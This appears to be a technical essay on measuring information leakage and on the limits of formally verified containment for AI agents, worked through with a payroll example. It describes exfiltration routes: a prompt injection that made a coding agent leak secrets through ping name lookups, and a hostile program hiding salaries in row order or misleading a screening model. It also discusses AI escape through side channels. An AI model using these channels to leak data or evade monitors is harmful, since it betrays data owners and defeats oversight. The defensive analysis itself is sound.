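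SeKVM's proof uses data oracles to separate such intentional releases from leaks. An oracle replaces the released data with values that do not depend on the secret. Suppose that S runs in a virtual machine on the payroll machine and sends out a file through the approved path. In the model, the oracle replaces the file's contents with 7, 3, 9, both in a run with one payroll and in a run with another. Any difference that the observer can still see between the runs must have come by some other path.

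This makes the oracle stricter than delimited release in one respect. Suppose S sends out the whole payroll, as permitted, but also leaves Ana's salary in a page that the observer can read. Delimited release compares only runs that release the same values, here the same payroll, so it never detects the extra copy. With an oracle, the two runs can have different payrolls, and the page shows a difference.

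But the oracle replaces whatever the virtual machine sends out, encrypted or not. If S sends the payroll unencrypted through the approved path, the theorem still holds even though the salaries become public.

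## Measuring how much a permitted channel carries

SeKVM's theorem holds whether the approved path carries one bit or the whole payroll. Noninterference doesn't distinguish small leaks from large ones either, because a login check that tells an attacker "wrong password" violates it just as a program that prints the password does. Quantitative information flow measures leakage, the number of bits an observer learns about a secret. The company can use this measure to set a limit on what R releases and compare that limit with the size of the secret.

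### A program as a channel

The theory treats a program as a channel that takes a secret as input and produces an output. A table describes the channel completely, with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output. Each cell gives the probability of that output for that secret.

*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) uses a small login program as an example. The password is 00, 01, 10 or 11, each equally likely. The program prints 0 if the password is 01 and prints 1 otherwise.

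| Password | Chance of printing 0 | Chance of printing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

If all the rows were the same, the program would satisfy noninterference.

Shannon leakage measures how much the output reduces the observer's uncertainty. The uncertainty about a secret X is its entropy,

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x. Four equally likely passwords have an entropy of 2 bits. If the program prints 0, the observer knows the password and no uncertainty remains. If it prints 1, three passwords remain and the entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. The program prints 1 three times in four, so the average remaining entropy is 1.189 bits and the Shannon leakage is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

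Min-entropy leakage measures how much the output improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Let V(X) be the probability of the likeliest secret, and V(X|Y) the average chance of a correct guess after seeing the output Y. The leakage is

log₂ (V(X|Y) / V(X)).

For the login program, V(X) is 1/4. After a 0 the observer is sure to guess correctly, and after a 1 the chance is 1/3, so V(X|Y) = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The chance of a correct guess has doubled, so the leakage is 1 bit.

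Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that each measure is zero exactly when a program satisfies noninterference, provided that the program is deterministic and always finishes, and that every input has some chance of occurring.

### Smith's two programs

The two measures can give very different results. Geoffrey Smith showed this in 2009 with a pair of programs, and Bultan (2021) works out the numbers in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*. The secret X is a random number of 8k bits, so if k is 32, X has 256 bits, like a typical signing key.

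- The one-in-eight program prints X if X is divisible by 8, and prints 1 otherwise.
- The low-bits program always prints the last k + 1 bits of X, which is 33 bits here.

| | One-in-eight program | Low-bits program |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 32.17 bits | 33 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 253 bits | 33 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key in one try afterwards | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2²²³ |

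The one-in-eight program is slightly safer by Shannon leakage, although it gives away the entire key in one run out of eight. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, explains that Shannon's measure suits a communication line used many times, where the average matters. An attacker may see only one output, but that can be enough to learn the key.

Measuring the average number of guesses the attacker needs would not reveal the problem either. The one-in-eight program leaves an average of more than 2²⁵⁴ guesses, because the attacker learns almost nothing in seven of every eight runs, while the low-bits program leaves about 2²²².

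### Attackers with other goals

An attacker may not need the exact secret. A competitor, for example, might need Ana's salary only to the nearest thousand. An attacker may also get several guesses, as a thief might with three tries at a bank card's code. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique cover the case where an attacker is penalized for a wrong guess.

To cover such cases, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith introduced g-leakage. A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's gain, from 0 to 1, for choosing w when the secret is x. For the competitor, g is 1 if w is within 500 of Ana's salary and 0 otherwise. The leakage is the logarithm of the attacker's best expected gain after seeing the output divided by the best expected gain before seeing it. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only an exact guess counts.

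The company doesn't know what every attacker wants or already knows, so it can use the channel's min-entropy capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage for any starting probabilities of the secrets. Mestel reports a result, known as the "miracle" theorem, that leakage under any gain function never exceeds this capacity. The limit also covers other secrets related to the input. If the payroll contains clues that a department will close, R's output can't multiply the analyst's chance of guessing the closure by more than the capacity allows.

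### Counting the possible outputs

For a deterministic program, the capacity is log₂ n, where n is the number of different outputs it can produce. If the most likely secret has probability p, an attacker who guesses before seeing the output is right with probability p. After seeing an output, the attacker's best guess is the most likely secret that produces it. That secret has probability at most p, so each output adds at most p to the attacker's overall chance of guessing correctly. The total is at most n × p, or n times the chance before seeing the output. The leakage is therefore at most log₂ n, and it reaches this limit if all secrets are equally likely.

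If the program makes random choices, the capacity is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the table. No entry exceeds 1, so the capacity is still at most log₂ n. The program that printed a secret bit correctly 99% of the time has a capacity of log₂(0.99 + 0.99), about 0.99 bits. A program that prints a fair coin toss has a capacity of log₂(0.5 + 0.5), which is 0.

The company can use this limit without knowing anything about S. R only has to check that each answer belongs to a fixed set, and the size of that set limits the leakage whatever S does. The table applies the limit to several kinds of answer. The last column assumes that the signing key has reached S, perhaps through a timing channel, and gives the attacker's best chance of guessing the key after one answer.

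| What R lets through | Limit in bits | Chance of guessing a random 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 1 | 1 in 2²⁵⁵ |
| yes, no or a failure message | 1.6 | about 1 in 2²⁵⁴ |
| one of 16 labels | 4 | 1 in 2²⁵² |
| ten averages from 20,000 to 300,000, to the nearest thousand | about 81 | about 1 in 2¹⁷⁵ |
| ten averages from 20,000 to 300,000, to the dollar | about 181 | about 1 in 2⁷⁵ |
| 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | about 16,600 | certain |

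Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Sixteen tokens carry 266 bits, enough for a 256-bit key, so a 1,000-token answer has room for 62 such keys.

Small sets of answers protect long keys well but short secrets less well. For example, ten averages to the dollar can carry the exact salaries of ten people. Even an answer from a small set can be harmful, because the harm also depends on what the answer means.

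The count must include everything the observer can see. If R may deliver one of 16 labels at any second within an hour, there are 16 × 3,600 = 57,600 possible outputs, and the limit rises from 4 bits to 15.8.

Outputs are also easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secrets and send them out with `ping`. The command tests whether another computer responds, and the agent could run it without human approval. Before contacting the computer, `ping` looks up its name on the network, and the attacker received the secrets as part of that name. Fifty letters and digits can encode a 256-bit key.

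### Repeated runs

The limits add up over repeated runs. If R chooses one of n answers each time, m answers can form nᵐ different sequences, so they can carry at most log₂ nᵐ = m × log₂ n bits. Sixty-four labels from a set of 16 can therefore carry a 256-bit key, and 18 yes-or-no answers can carry an 18-bit salary. Answers can reveal a secret together even if each one is true and permitted, as the two averages revealed Ana's salary.

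Adding up the limits for each answer may overestimate the leakage because some sequences of answers can't occur. Suppose a password checker allows ten different guesses and gives a one-bit answer to each, for a total of 10 bits. At most one guess can be right, so the attacker can see only eleven different sequences of answers, which lowers the limit to log₂ 11, about 3.5 bits.

Mestel proved that this counting method works for any deterministic system, even if both sides choose their actions based on what they have seen. The capacity is the logarithm of the largest number of output sequences that the observer could see under a single strategy.

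Mestel also showed that in deterministic systems with two users and finitely many states, the limit on the total grows either linearly or logarithmically with running time, and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. Mestel interprets linear growth as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe.

A machine that gives the analyst one of 16 labels a day leaks up to 4 bits a day, and this grows linearly to 1,460 bits a year. If the machine instead has a progress light that blinks every second until S stops it permanently, the analyst can distinguish 86,401 cases after a day, which is 16.4 bits. Another day adds only one more bit. As with the program that counted up to the salary, this limit protects a long key but not a salary.

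### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting total outgoing data works best for very large secrets. Suppose a machine holds the weights of a language model, the numbers the model learned in training. At 16 bits each, 100 billion weights take up 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes. A thief who controlled every word of the machine's answers would need about 96 million answers of 1,000 tokens to get all the weights out. If the machine may send no more than 1 gigabyte a day, the theft takes at least 200 days, which gives the operators time to notice it.

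A thief who accepts a less exact copy can store each weight in 4 bits, which reduces the total to 50 gigabytes and the time to 50 days. The operators can't set the limit below what their customers need. If a service sends customers a terabyte of data a day, a thief who could use all of that capacity would get the full 200 gigabytes out in under five hours. The limit must apply to all recipients together, because a thief could otherwise get around it by opening many accounts.

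A limit of a gigabyte a day does nothing for the signing key, which is only 32 bytes long.

### Why a limit is harder to verify than noninterference

Counting R's possible answers assumes the worst about S. To allow richer answers, the company could try to prove that a particular program leaks less than its output format permits. Yasuoka and Terauchi call the general problem of deciding whether a given program leaks at most a given number of bits, q, the bounding problem.

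When q is 0, checking that a program's capacity is at most q bits is the same as checking noninterference, and self-composition needs only two copies of the program. To show that the capacity exceeds 1 bit, a checker needs three runs with the same public input and three different outputs. For any whole number q, showing that the capacity exceeds q bits takes 2^q + 1 such runs, and Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that no smaller number is always enough.

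| Limit q, in bits | Copies that the checker must run together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 16 | 65,537 |
| 81 | about 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

This method cannot check a limit on Shannon leakage, even for a fixed q, if all secrets are equally likely. Even if the runs a checker has seen reveal their secrets completely, they could come from a program with vastly more possible secrets that prints the same output for all the others. The average leakage of that program would be close to zero.

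The bounding problem also appears harder than checking noninterference for programs with no loops and only true-or-false variables. If such a program violates noninterference, two secrets that give different outputs are a short proof of the violation. Deciding whether it leaks more than q bits is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs make a logical formula true. Researchers believe that such counting problems are strictly harder than problems whose yes answers have short proofs.

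Testers can instead estimate leakage from sample runs. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) lists statistical tools for this and notes that a system's channel table grows exponentially with the number of its components. Estimates can help with a fixed program, but they don't limit what code generated later will leak. They would also probably miss the leak in a program that prints the key on only one input in a trillion.

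An easier approach is to compare a program with a model program that leaks an acceptable amount. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, proved that two copies of each are enough to check that the program leaks no more than the model, whatever the probabilities of the secrets. For deterministic programs, this means that any two secrets that give different outputs in the program must also give different outputs in the model. The company could write a model that prints only the department averages and check R against it. This amounts to delimited release with the averages as the marked expressions. If the checker instead assumes that all secrets are equally likely, again no fixed number of copies is enough for the comparison.

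### Estimating the flow through a language model

Agents often have to produce free text, for which counting the possible outputs gives a very high limit on how much the channel can carry. Tracking labels leads to label creep, because any token in a language model's input may influence any token it writes afterwards. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how strongly each part of the input influences a particular output.

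Their method, Geometric Information Flow, uses the fact that a language model converts each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a passage in the input, and imagine adding a little random noise with variance τ to its embeddings while leaving the rest of the input unchanged.
2. Define the flow as the Shannon leakage from the noise to the next token that the model writes. If the noise barely changes the probabilities of the possible tokens, the flow is small.
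3. Approximate the model near this input by a simpler channel for which the leakage has a formula, ½ log det(I + τM). The matrix M records how strongly noise in each direction changes the token probabilities, and I is the identity matrix.

In the paper's example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, which the agent obeys. The method estimates that 82 bits flow from the hidden instruction to the recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from neutral text.

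These figures measure how much the output reveals about artificial noise, not how much an observer could learn about a secret. A proof checked in the proof assistant Lean 4 shows that the true flow from the noise is at most the score plus an error that becomes negligible relative to τ as τ approaches zero. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes near the input, so it doesn't cover replacing one word with another, which changes the embedding by a large amount.

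In practice, the system also approximates the score by estimating a simpler quantity from a few random probes. Compared with exact values, the estimates had a mean squared error of 30.5 with one probe and 0.056 with 64. One probe was already enough to rank input tokens accurately, with a correlation of 0.96 to the exact ranking. The evaluation therefore uses the scores to rank passages and doesn't rely on their values in bits.

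The researchers tested these rankings on runs by six language models. Two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and MSB, contain hidden instructions, and a third, AgentDAM, tests whether agents that use websites reveal private data. For each run, the researchers calculated what share of the highest-scoring input tokens belonged to hidden instructions or private data. The table uses the top 50 tokens and gives the probability that this share is higher in a run that violated the policy than in one that did not. Random scores would give 0.5. The comparison method, RTBAS, uses the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token.

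| Tasks | GIF | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The rankings can also make reviewing an agent's actions cheaper. On AgentDojo and MSB, Qwen 3 8B, a small model given only the three most influential passages, matched GPT-5.5 given the full record, at less than an eightieth of the cost. A smaller model than the one that wrote the output can calculate the scores. Using one about 200 times smaller changed the combined measure of missed violations and false alarms by at most 0.7 percentage points.

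A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. In another example, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public comment that included a neighbour's name but not his home address. The method gave the address a score of zero, which Štorek and colleagues describe as certifying zero flow. Noninterference would require the comment to be the same for every possible address, but the score covers only tiny changes to the embeddings of one address in one set of notes. A score of zero would not rule out the model wording the comment differently for odd and even house numbers, which would reveal one bit of the address.

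## Why a proof of containment says little when the permitted channels are rich

Unlike an estimated score, a theorem about isolation covers every program that S might run, but it restricts only the flows that its policy forbids. The more the company lets R release, the less the theorem rules out. Some policies forbid no flows, and a correct proof about such a policy is no evidence that the company's payroll is safe.

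### Policies that every machine satisfies

Suppose the policy has an arrow between every two domains. Every domain may then influence every observer, so purging never deletes an action, and a run is identical to its purged version. The definition of security compares only these two, so every deterministic machine satisfies it, including one that copies the signing key into the analyst's folder.

Nobody would choose that policy, but a few reasonable arrows can come close to it. Suppose the company connects the payroll machine to the internet, which we treat as a domain N. S downloads packages, so the policy needs S ⇝ N and N ⇝ S. The signing service publishes signed updates, so the policy also needs K ⇝ N. Information about K may now travel to S through N. Route policies let each domain on a path pass on everything it could know, so this policy allows the signing service to publish its key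 as well as its signatures. To rule out publishing the key, the company would have to put a small component between K and N and prove separately that it releases only signatures.

Delimited release can also be satisfied trivially. It compares only starting memories that give the marked expressions the same values. If R's code marks the whole payroll file, the definition compares only memories with identical payrolls. A deterministic program treats identical payrolls identically, so every such program whose only secret is the payroll satisfies the definition. A release clause like Komodo's has the same weakness if an enclave may return any value.

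Similar theorems exist for agent frameworks, the software that turns a language model's output into actions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the model as an arbitrary component that may return any value of a fixed action type, and proves that a small framework called PocketFlow never produces an effect that its policy forbids. How much this guarantees depends on the action type. If the actions are "read the column names" and "submit a query", the policy can specify what each may do. If one of them is "run this shell command", that single action can do anything the shell can.

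The policy could permit every command, leaving the company to rely on whatever limits the shell, or it could try to judge the text of each command. *Sandlock* lets the surrounding software see each command's name and arguments, but treats them only as a warning sign, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version. Moon and Varshney also assume that every outside effect passes through the modelled actions. Containment of an agent with a shell depends mostly on the sandbox, kernel and hardware underneath, which engineers in their design audit but do not prove correct.

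### From one number to an open network

The payroll machine shows how the guarantee shrinks. The table covers the case where the kernel proof holds and everything S sends out goes through R.

| What R lets through | Limit on what one release reveals about the payroll | What S can cause |
|---|---|---|
| one average, to the dollar | about 18 bits | the analyst gets a wrong average, or Ana's salary in its place |
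| 1,000 tokens of text | about 16,600 bits, room for over 900 salaries | the analyst gets a list of salaries, or a convincing false explanation |
| a program that the company then runs | the same as for text while the program is only a file, and none once it runs | whatever the host lets the program do |
| any network traffic | none, apart from the speed of the connection | anyone can receive the payroll and send S instructions |

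The theorem that information about the payroll leaves the sandbox only through R is true in all four rows. It supports a useful limit in the first row, but in the last row R only forwards data, so the company learns from the theorem only which channel the payroll left through.

Restricting which computers S may contact gives less protection than it seems to. Sandlock's designers call lists of permitted addresses necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker's service can sit behind the same address as a legitimate one. Sandlock can also check the method, host and path of each web request, but for encrypted traffic the sandboxed program must accept a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt the traffic. A request to a permitted page can still contain text that S wrote, so the limit from the second row applies to each request. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that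 their AI agents had reached the systems of outside organisations during evaluations.

### What happens after the analyst reads the answer

The model ends when R's output arrives in the analyst's folder. Suppose S returns ten correct averages and a note falsely claiming that an accounting error has inflated Ana's salary, and the analyst believes it and cuts her pay. The policy allowed S to influence the analyst through R, so the theorem still holds.

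Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee for this reason. Their policies can refer to actions, action arguments and system state, but not to what a message means. Extending a theorem to cover the analyst would require a model of how people react to text. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody knows how to build one, because a chatbot's designer can't know whether a reader will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Even defining a harmful answer is difficult, since a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context.

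One response is to use communication protocols that would prevent an AI system from sending messages complex enough to manipulate people. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) proposes this but leaves open how much information could safely pass. Short messages make manipulation harder, but they can still be wrong. If the analyst asks whether a department is over budget and S falsely answers "yes", people could lose their jobs because of one bit.

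### Code that the company runs

Suppose the analyst wants the averages every month, so S returns a script and the company runs it on the host. The script could not have accessed the signing key inside the sandbox, but on the host it has the host's permissions, which may include reading the key. The theorem about the sandbox remains true, because S never read the key from inside it. But by running the script, the company let S influence the host, which its policy had forbidden.

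The company can check the script first, but by Rice's theorem no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it ever sends the key anywhere. A checker that always gives an answer must therefore reject some harmless scripts or accept some harmful ones. Testing has a similar limit, because a script could compute correct averages in every test and do something else in March.

The company can avoid this problem by restricting the language, because Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express any computation. If S may write only queries of the form "average of this column by department", no query can send the key anywhere, because the language can't refer to it. R then only needs to check that the query has the right form, but the company loses every analysis the language can't express. Alternatively, the company can run the script in a second sandbox with no access to the key,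 but it then has to decide what may leave that sandbox.

Another way is to require S to supply a proof with the script, and have R run only scripts whose proofs pass. George Necula proposed this, under the name proof-carrying code, in his 1998 thesis. R can check a proof mechanically and quickly, but S has to find it, which can be very hard. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this because R no longer decides whether a script is harmless. R rejects every script that lacks a valid proof, including harmless ones.

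This may be less of an obstacle in practice than the theorem suggests. Dougherty points out in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* that most real code is far simpler than the worst cases. Someone could write a program that crashes only if a famous unsolved conjecture is false, but no reviewer would approve it. Dougherty favours a system in which an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people.

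The specification then determines how much the proof is worth. Compare two that the company might write for the payroll script:

1. The output is ten whole numbers between 20,000 and 300,000.
2. For every payroll, the output is the list of department averages in alphabetical order, rounded to the nearest thousand, and the script reads only the payroll file and changes nothing else.

A script that returns ten people's salaries meets the first specification, and S can give a valid proof that it does. The second specification allows only one output for each payroll, so S can hide information only in the timing. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes the general point that when machines produce and check the proofs, people still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

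This is easy to check for the averages. Dougherty limits the approach mainly to pure functions, which compute a result and do nothing else, and expects that useful specifications for code with side effects will remain out of reach for a long time. The approach would not cover installing packages or sending emails, which agents do often.

### What the proof still guarantees

The kernel proof is still useful. Suppose the policy has no path from K to S, and R releases a 1,000-token answer. The answer has room for dozens of keys, but within the proof's model, S would write the same text whatever the key was, because its output can carry only information that has reached it. The company can therefore allow longer answers without weakening the protection of the key, a substantial benefit if it would otherwise have to examine every answer for hidden copies.

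The company can use the same reasoning to protect the payroll if it divides the task. Sandlock supports chains of stages with different permissions. One stage, S₁, downloads the packages and never sees the payroll. It passes them to S₂, which reads the payroll but has no network connection. The policy lets N and S₁ influence each other and lets S₁ influence S₂, but it does not let S₂ influence S₁ or N. Noninterference between the payroll and the internet is then a demanding requirement again, even though S₁ has an open network connection. However, the packages could contain hostile code, so the company still has to limit what S₂ may send to the analyst.

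Narrow interfaces also keep their value as models improve. If R accepts one of 16 labels, a more capable model may choose its label more cleverly, but it can't send more than 4 bits. A company that relies on testing a model's behaviour has to repeat the test for the next model. Moon and Varshney do not have to trust the model, its training or its prompts.

Reviewers still have to trust the policy, the definitions that link the abstract model to the running code, the assumption that every real effect passes through the modelled actions, the proof checker and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes in the model's choices. They can examine this list far more thoroughly than every program an agent writes, and they may also notice a line that lets S send anything to the internet.

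Reviewers can miss such a line, and the proof won't reveal it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and finds that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does nothing about mistakes in the policy. One precaution is to test the policy itself. Moon and Varshney use language models to write specifications, and their system rejects those that are vacuous or don't distinguish good behaviour from bad. The payroll company could similarly write a version of R that sends out the whole payroll and confirm that the proof fails.

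### Letting a language model screen what leaves

If the analyst needs free text, the company can't list the acceptable answers in advance. It could instead have a second language model read each answer and block any that reveals a salary. Two studies from 2026 tested versions of this idea.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that hold one person's private records and talk to others. Ordinary code intercepts every message or document the assistant tries to send. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, and the assistant has read protected records, the code calls a separate language model. This screening model receives only those records and the proposed output, not the conversation, and labels the output SAFE or BLOCKED.

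The evaluation compared FlowSeal with five prompt-based defences on up to 105 scenarios, with three runs of each in the main tests. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items across all the attacks tested. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the most useful alternative.

| Version of FlowSeal | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
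| screening model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| screening model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| interceptor removed | 28.4% | 81.2% |

Blocking everything made the assistant useless partly because the data owners in this test ignored all requests for permission. The two replacements correspond to the extreme policies for R. Without the model's judgement, the surrounding code could protect the records or let the assistant work, but not both.

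FlowSeal has a theorem that no output derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the screening model wrongly answers SAFE. The paper's conclusion calls this a formal guarantee, but the difficult part is screening correctly, which the theorem does not cover. Shim and colleagues report that the screening model's main failure is missing paraphrased information. It also blocks some harmless messages that only mention a record by name. In tests where the owner was willing to give permission, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences.

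Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, narrow what an agent can disclose before it sends anything. For each exchange between agents, the application supplies a short list of possible disclosures. A scheduling agent, for example, could send its user's full reasons for being busy, a summary, a statement that some time is free, or one chosen time. The system discards candidates that break the rules or don't give the recipient enough information for its task, then picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. Code attaches limits to the chosen message, including who may receive it, how long it remains valid, and whether anyone may forward or store it.

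They tested it on 200 scenarios with each of three small open models. To measure leakage, they had five automated attackers guess a private fact, first from the public result alone and then with the agents' internal messages as well. The last column gives the largest gain in accuracy from the internal messages.

| What agents may send | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
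| everything | 37.3% | 32.6 |
| text rewritten to remove private content | 32.5% | 6.3 |
| a fixed receipt | 52.8% | 3.5 |
| MNC, basic version | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| MNC with a limit on total estimated risk | 47.3% | 2.6 |
| the same, with a trusted broker for difficult cases | 37.8% | 1.7 |

The fixed receipt reduced leakage as much as the basic version of MNC did, so most of the gain in privacy seems to have come from the narrow format. MNC also enforces limits on how released text is used later. When two systems released identical text, the one without enforced limits allowed 99.9% of forbidden uses, such as forwarding a message or reading it after it had expired, while MNC allowed 0.4%. The code that enforces these limits is ordinary code that checks explicit rules, so engineers could in principle prove it correct.

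A receipt isn't always enough, so Xu and colleagues also tested 400 tasks that required some evidence derived from private data. Sharing everything completed 86.5% of the tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. Basic MNC completed 68.4% and reduced the exposure to 4.2%. They say their results are specific to the benchmarks and do not claim a universal privacy guarantee.

Low measured leakage is useful, but it describes only the attacks that somebody tried. In the FlowSeal study, an earlier defence that checked for consent leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of private items under attacks its designers already knew about, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks. A theorem over all sequences of actions would have covered the new attacks in advance.

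Attackers can also try repeatedly. One of the new attacks obtained private information in 1% of runs against FlowSeal. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

The payroll machine also poses a harder problem than either study tested. Shim and colleagues assume that the assistant is trustworthy and that the attacker is an outsider who asks it questions. On the payroll machine, the program that writes the text may be hostile. It could hide a salary in the order of the rows, where a screening model would find nothing to flag, or write text that misleads the screening model. Screening is therefore a reasonable extra protection for the payroll, but the key needs protection that doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

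### The dispute over provable containment

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proofs are the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people, because no level of intelligence enables a system to prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. They want hardware that runs a program only with a proof that the program meets its specification, and they would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. People would control the specifications, with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and proofs. That work has taken people enormous effort even for a system as small as seL4.

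*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a related approach that combines a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the verifier assesses whether the AI or its output meets the specification according to that model. Where a full proof is impossible, the verifier could give a weaker quantitative guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of harm. The approach works with any method of confinement. In the payroll example, the world model could include the analyst and the host, so the guarantee would extend beyond R.

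Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the threats that matter involve the physical world and people. He points out that engineers used formal tools to rule out certain failures in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that these tools gave no guarantee about the landing itself. According to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission. He also notes that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the system at the other end is the one a proof describes.

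A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he had made the proposals sound harder than they are. For example, Dickson discusses simulating a whole human body to decide whether a DNA sequence is harmful, while the proposals include a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That guarantee is much closer to a policy on R's outputs. People would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence they missed.

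Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach, and the discussion beneath it reached the hardest case, an AI able to exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes every way a person might respond. A model in which the analyst may do anything after reading any text would be sound, but then no text would be safe and R could release nothing. A model that assumes the analyst reacts sensibly would permit useful answers, but the guarantee would fail if the assumption were wrong. Another critic dismissed the idea that anyone could build models that are both sound and useful.

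In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to world models in general. He thinks they move the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would prefer to analyse threats directly. He also doubts that using AI only as a tool will keep it safe, because anyone can repeatedly ask the tool which action to take and carry out its answers automatically. On the payroll machine, R might release only one of 16 labels, but those 4 bits are enough to destroy the payroll if the host automatically obeys a label that means "delete the payroll".

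The world also may not match any model we write now. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel's warning that a proof about a real-world AI system could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. A more ordinary example is that seL4's model leaves out timing leaks.

Both sides see value in verified software. Dickson expects verified code to make critical infrastructure more reliable, and Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Writing proofs has also become easier since Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, as Moon and Varshney's largely automated proof about PocketFlow shows. But easier proofs don't settle the main disagreement, which is whether anyone can specify safety in the outside world precisely enough to prove it.

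Dougherty accepts that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could probably still escape from a verified box through side channels, so he treats proofs as one layer of defence among several. He reports that Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world too. For the signing key, that gap consists mostly of assumptions about hardware and configuration, which engineers can list and test, but closing it for the analyst would require a reliable theory of what people do with what they read.
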